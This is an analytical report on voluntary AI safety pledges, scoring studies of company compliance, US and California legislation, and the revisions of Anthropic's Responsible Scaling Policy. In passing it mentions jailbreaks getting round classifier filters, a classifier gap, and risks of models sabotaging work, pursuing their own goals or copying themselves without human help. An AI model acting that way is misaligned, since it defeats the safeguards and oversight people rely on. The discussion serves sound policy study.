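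The main proposal for such a statute is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December nobody had formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

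If Congress passed the draft as written, states would probably lose the power to enforce frontier safety frameworks for three years. The frameworks' legal force would then depend on what the federal law required and who could enforce it. The White House accord could not replace state enforcement because it has no penalties.

Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes. Even then, Anthropic wants the override to be narrow and to leave intact claims under ordinary state law, which would preserve negligence suits. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. It wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing, as well as stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI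 control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules could burden smaller competitors but might still be necessary.

California's legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Assembly Bill 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Senate Bill 27 goes much further and would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Those duties would apply regardless of what a company had voluntarily promised. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the House draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements, so Congress may decide whether the state can enforce them.

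## Government pledges checked against what companies disclosed

AI companies have made three main sets of pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and to the White House again in 2026. None carries a penalty. The White House also did not set up a system to monitor the 2023 pledges, so outsiders have had to check them against whatever the companies chose to publish.

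The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge on evidence available by the end of 2024. On average, the companies had publicly shown that they were doing about half of what they had promised.

### Eight promises and 30 questions

The White House text contains eight loosely worded promises over three pages. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text, and answered every question for every company, a total of 480 judgements.

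| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
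| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had taken the action being scored. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They first read each company's main documents, such as model reports and safety policies, and then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.

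Two of the four researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so many of the questions were hard to judge. All four then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. They blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

The pledge also left some doubt about which models it covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. By September, when more companies signed, it applied to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company's leading model at the end of 2024.

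### How one phrase became a score

In the seventh promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which usually deal with misuse of a product. To earn a point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

| Company | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Inflection | Safety checks before launch, and teams with authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users | 1 |
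| Adobe | An AI ethics engineering team, but no clear evidence of its powers | 0 |
| Amazon | Staff training on fairness and privacy, but nothing on the team's powers | 0 |
| Anthropic | A company-wide aim of speeding up safety work, but nothing on the team's powers | 0 |

Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Most of the other 14 companies had probably never thought to describe their safety teams' authority in public, and the White House had not asked them to. It is unlikely that all 14 had powerless safety teams.

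The scorers were more generous elsewhere. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse material harder to detect.

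### What the scores show

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% on the journal's website, but the published paper gives 54% in its summary and 53.3% in its results. The figure to use is 53.3%, because the totals in the detailed table add up to 256 out of 480 points.

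The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight promises. Protecting weights is also the promise that matters most if a thief could copy a dangerous model and remove its safeguards.

The best result was high partly because eight companies that made no models producing audio or images still received all four points each for marking such content. Those points account for 32 of the 256. Without those questions for those companies, the average would be exactly 50%.

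Companies did best on disclosures that also promoted their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI safety institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The researchers did not give some companies credit for everything they claimed. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

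### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the pledge better. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had only five months.

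The kind of company probably matters more than when it signed. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier safety, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made a company more diligent.

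Companies also earned points for Forum membership itself, because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies. This could account for at most two points out of 30, or about seven of the 34 percentage points by which members led non-members. The members were mostly large developers that had safety staff and regularly published technical reports. Some of the later signatories barely developed models, so promises to protect model weights made little sense for them.

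### Why a score is not a measure of compliance

Public reporting was the only one of the eight promises that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored zero on them. It might have good reason to stay quiet about security, since details of its defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company earned each of the security points, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

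A high score has the opposite weakness, because a company can describe a practice without following it properly. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared.

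Even an accurate score would not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI described testing by outside experts in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, four months before it signed. Adobe founded its alliance for labelling digital content in 2019. Both companies earned points for continuing work they had begun without any promise to the White House.

To estimate the effect of the pledge, researchers would need scores from before and after it, for companies that signed and for similar ones that did not:

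effect = (signatories' score after − before) − (other companies' score after − before)

Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories' scores rose from 43% to 53% while those of similar companies that had not signed rose from 30% to 38%. The pledge would then account for two percentage points of the signatories' increase, because the other eight reflect a trend that affected both groups. Wang and colleagues had only the signatories' later score. Reconstructing an earlier score would be hard, and finding a good comparison group would be harder because most leading American developers had signed by September 2023.

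They recommend that future pledges be precise and suit the kind of company that signs them. They also recommend that each company be required to report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what it has done and whether it would have done it without the pledge. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists its actions alongside the commitments they relate to. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check but does not verify them.

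### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model at all. The companies also promised to be open about how they were doing this, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

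The list compiled by METR in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, shows where the 20 eventual signatories stood.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published between Seoul and Paris | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Published only a draft by the Paris summit | xAI |
| Published by March 2025 | NVIDIA |
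| Published a different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The other gaps have lasted. Zhu's collection still held only twelve companies' frameworks in September 2026, so eight of the 20 signatories have not done what they promised. No government has announced any consequence for them.

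Signing the pledge cannot have caused the three companies that already had frameworks to publish them. The best evidence that the pledge had some effect is that five frameworks came out around the week of the Paris summit. Companies acting independently would be unlikely to finish similar documents so close together, and the European Union's rules for their models did not apply until August. The deadline therefore probably made some of them publish sooner, and may have made a few publish at all, though publishing a framework is one of the easiest promises a company can make.

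DeepSeek and Alibaba, which neither signed nor published a framework, can be roughly compared with the companies that signed. But both are Chinese, and companies already willing to write a framework had more reason to sign. Z.ai, a Chinese company that did sign, has not published a framework either.

Companies also have to implement the frameworks they publish. When the Future of Life Institute looked at progress in 2026, Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented. The institute listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, two years after the Seoul summit. It could not independently verify any of these descriptions.

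### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than any one pledge. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators across six subjects, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and test results, and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the subjects they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each subject, then averaged the six subject grades. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

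| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
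| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C. The C is consistent with how the institute converts the other companies' scores into letters. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in the previous edition, published in late 2025, and only Meta's grade rose.

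The reviewers found several gaps in areas that the earlier pledges covered. No company had run a trial of how much its current leading model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after it had been using the model widely in-house for some time. It also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body of serious incidents, although California's law now requires it to report some.

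The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pause commitments. Its reviewers say, for example, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the commitments in its earlier frameworks. The retreat matters for the Seoul pledge because the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks made no exception for competition. The finding is also stronger evidence than most of the index's grades, because it rests on public texts rather than the reviewers' judgement.

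### How far to trust the grades

The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* names Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj among them. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A reader who opposes the ban would leave out the first indicator, and one who thinks companies have no duty to answer a campaign group would leave out the second.

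Leaving them out would probably change little, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in all six subjects, in that order or with tied grades. The reviewers' opinions are more likely to affect how low the grades are than which companies lead. But a panel worried about catastrophe might favour companies that talk about it, which could also affect the order. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add the safety controls. That might excuse some missing safeguards, but it hardly excuses the absence of the framework Mistral promised in Seoul.

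The index has the same weakness as the earlier Wang study. Its creators admit that they cannot always tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that they must assume official reports are truthful. They also leave out companies' spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, so the index has no grade for the area where the Wang study found the worst results.

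Three of the index's ten indicators for information sharing concern government schemes: the Seoul pledge, the EU's Code of Practice and a reporting system run for the G7 countries. Reviewers also gave Mistral and Z.ai some credit on safety frameworks just for signing commitments. The index is therefore a poor test of whether pledges work, since a company can raise its grade by making one.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because companies would have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire if they did not care about the result. A company that cares about its grade may improve its safety, or may just publish more about it.

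### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign this one. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models:

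1. The company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the model does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

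The four layers specify who checks whom, but they set no capability threshold and do not define when a company should stop. A company with lax standards could therefore have all four layers and an auditor who truthfully confirms that it follows those standards.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

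Congress was not close to adding anything stronger. On the day of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election. Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One bill came from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). One senator's objection can stop a bill on the fast track, so the blocked attempts do not show how a full vote would have gone. But the stalled talks and blocked bills suggest that the companies had little reason to fear that a federal law would soon follow if they ignored the accord.

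### Five promises with dates

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to several with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | Promise | Evidence to look for | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
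| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's leader, size and powers | Whether it can delay a release in practice |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work | How much the auditor can see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself | Whether the company will keep to it |
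| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The text of the standards | Whether they are strict enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check compliance | The date and the members' names | What the committee learned and decided |

A company has to announce only the roadmap. It could meet the other four deadlines without telling the public, so its silence in January would not prove that it had missed them. The last promise is weaker still, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but fails to do so has not broken it. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

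This time, outsiders have a record of what several of the companies were doing beforehand. The index's reviewers found in June 2026 that Google DeepMind had no internal or external audit mechanism for its framework. They found no sign that xAI had a serious safety team or any audit or oversight body, and reported that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. If these companies hire an auditor and give a board committee real authority, outsiders will be able to see the change. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviews, and OpenAI already has an internal group that advises on safety, so either company could meet some of the deadlines by renaming an existing arrangement.

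Amazon and Microsoft are a rough comparison group because they did not sign the accord but publish safety frameworks and operate under many of the same laws as the signatories. Those laws include New York's, which takes effect the day after the first deadline. If Amazon and Microsoft hire similar auditors at about the same time as the signatories, the law or customer pressure is a more likely explanation than the accord. The accord is more likely to have had an effect if only the signatories hire them.

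## One company's policy over three years: Anthropic

Anthropic has had a frontier safety framework for longer than any other company and has disclosed more about how its framework works in practice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, explained most of the changes and admitted several lapses. Its history therefore offers the best chance of seeing whether a voluntary policy has practical force. However, most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or its employees, who have reasons to present the policy and its revisions favourably.

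### The 2023 promise and its first year

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones, while Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety procedures for their level.

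In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses.

| What the 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | What it changed in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests at least every three months | Finished one round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without amending the policy | Stopped fixing the tests in advance |
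| A serious effort to draw out a model's abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step | Replaced a numerical rule with a general duty to match a likely attacker's effort |
| Tests that give warning while a model is still well short of the threshold, with a sixfold margin in computing power | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish that margin | Dropped the fixed margin and asked for informal estimates |

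Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, which is believable for models of that period. Few companies would announce that they had finished a test three days late, so the list suggests that someone inside was checking the company's conduct against the policy. But the test that left out basic techniques mattered more than the late one, because such a test can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic dealt with most of the lapses by making the rule looser or less specific. It had some good technical reasons, since nobody could confidently predict the sixfold margin, but the changes meant that the same conduct would comply the next time.

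Two other changes from this period affected the pause commitment more directly. Under version 2.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger more testing, where before it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In March 2025, less than two months before it reached ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, had cited a promise of this kind to a sceptic as proof that the policy would halt development if necessary.

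### The filters of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it had concluded that it could no longer make a good case that the risk of the model helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon was low, although it had not shown that the model could give such help.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had described its plans for them in October 2024, so the rule predated the decision. The plans also included vetting for trusted users, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

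Karnofsky, by then on Anthropic's staff, gives the most useful testimony about the policy's effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. Getting the rest of the company to cooperate was the bigger obstacle. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that resell Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they knew that the company had publicly adopted the goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with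 the departments involved.

Writing down its reasoning also seems to have had a lasting effect on Anthropic. The company prepared a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later proposed changes to the filters, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky's account is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record that the policy changed the company's conduct. He was there, he describes a specific mechanism, and he was arguing at the time for replacing much of the policy, so he had less reason than most employees to exaggerate its achievements. But he is still an employee judging his own work, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Other companies added similar filters against biological weapons, which could mean that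 their own frameworks also worked or that prudence alone was enough.

The ASL-3 safeguards were also a moderate burden. Anthropic released the model and later described the burden on its operations as "reasonable". The episode shows that a policy can get a company to do difficult and unglamorous work, but it is poor evidence of what the company would have done if that work had required it to stop.

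It is uncertain how much protection the filters gave. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that a person could probably jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, which he considered a small obstacle for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Anthropic has since found and disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap must have opened within about four months of the activation.

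### The amendment eight days earlier

ASL-3 also included a security standard, meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard to cover fewer insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

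Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It said that a universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that works on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees had the skill to steal a model. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because even a single insider who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without filters.

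Whatever its merits, the change came when the old standard would have started to burden the company. Karnofsky reports that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he suspects that Anthropic would have met that lower requirement even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

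On the stricter reading of the security standard, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or admit a breach, while on the looser one the standard required little. In one month, Anthropic worked hard to meet the misuse standard, which it could reach, and amended the security standard, which on one reading it could not. A company trying to avoid both a delay and an open breach would have done the same. Karnofsky does credit the policy with building up the security team, though he worries that a focus on protecting weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

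### Pressure on the risk assessments

The next threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because when it released Claude Opus 4.5 it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

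Anthropic could meet that threshold by writing a report, but the later thresholds were harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that people generally took ASL-4 to mean protecting model weights against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, potentially for years. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years.

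He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare the safeguards on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His report of the pressure deserves more weight than his judgment of the calls, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it. But reporting the pressure also helped his case, since it was one of his main arguments for dropping the commitment. Still, his report matches what the simple economic model predicts when the same company runs the test and suffers the consequences of failing it.

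### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment does not appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

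| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, with an exception for competition | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | ASL-4 security at the higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
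| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, with an affirmative case due at the lower one | One threshold, at about the old higher level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no formal threshold | Removed |
| Sabotage by an AI system | Not a separate category | A separate category, with a duty to report on the risk |

Anthropic now sets out two plans, one that it intends to follow on its own and one that it recommends to every developer. They differ most on AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such AI make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal or misuse its models. It also recommends internal controls tight enough to stop the developer's own chief executive from getting round the rules. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records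 of its important development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out that the competitor clause had already made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. Under that policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Since the rewrite, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, because it then keeps the safeguards it started with.

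Version 3.0 also contains three additions:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give the company's view of the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.
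- An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

Two more commitments concern competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival at the frontier can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay its own models until it has done so. If one rival introduces a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models to do so.

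### Anthropic's three reasons

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that better models had arrived before they finished. With results this unclear, a pause might fail to persuade other companies or governments, but that does not make going ahead safe. In May 2025 Anthropic had treated the same kind of doubt as a reason for stricter safeguards.

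The second reason was political, as governments had moved slowly and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky gives this less importance than the company does. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not new and he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025, three months before the ASL-3 activation.

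The third was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic quoted RAND's finding that SL5, the top level on its security scale, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund say the standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was SL4, one level lower. RAND's finding therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the standard it gave up, although Karnofsky thought even SL4 would have required something close to a pause.

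All three depend on the claim that pausing alone would do harm. Karnofsky expects that it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and not want to join it. He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its competitor clause, but decided this would teach other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

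### The charge of broken promises

Critics replied that Anthropic had led people to expect something firmer. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He also produced a written exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the complainer could not have read the policy.

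Anthropic defends itself by saying that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the text did reserve that right. But the critics have better evidence about how people understood the policy. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from it, because people decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly based on the promise. He compares the impression with an earlier understanding, shared by him and others, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities.

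The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later. He wrote that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent", but promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and doing so did the company significant harm.

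Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the competitor clause later, or drop the promise openly and add something in exchange. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency. They also named promises that Anthropic could have kept even if other companies didn't make them, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

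That last criticism is hard to answer. The collective action problem can justify dropping a promise that would make a company fall behind its competitors, but it does not explain why Anthropic made so few binding promises that would have put it at little disadvantage.

### Whether the replacements worked

The new documents have so far turned out better than several critics expected. METR reviewed part of the first Risk Report, although the policy did not yet require outside review. Anthropic had argued in the original report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and by August the company rated the risk as "low". METR had helped develop the idea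 of such policies with Karnofsky, so it is not a complete outsider, but it still published its disagreement.

The second report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in its filters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company had revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. He assumed that Anthropic had not left out anything worse.

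The Roadmap's record is harder to judge. By April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security projects, but launching a project is not much of an achievement. A more demanding goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system. The company compared the system against reward programmes run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result. Even so, it did the work without any threat of a pause, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that the fear of public embarrassment can be enough.

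### The research threshold arrives

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes gave outsiders more power, notably the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to demand outside reviews. Others redefined thresholds, including the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic rewrote in May. That threshold had covered models that could significantly help a team make a weapon far more harmful than COVID-19. It now extends to weapons with harm comparable to COVID-19's, but a model must give more help to meet it, enough to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

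The research threshold changed most often. In February Anthropic defined it as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April it specified that progress meant the abilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is believable, but each clarification also ruled out a reading under which Anthropic might have crossed the threshold earlier.

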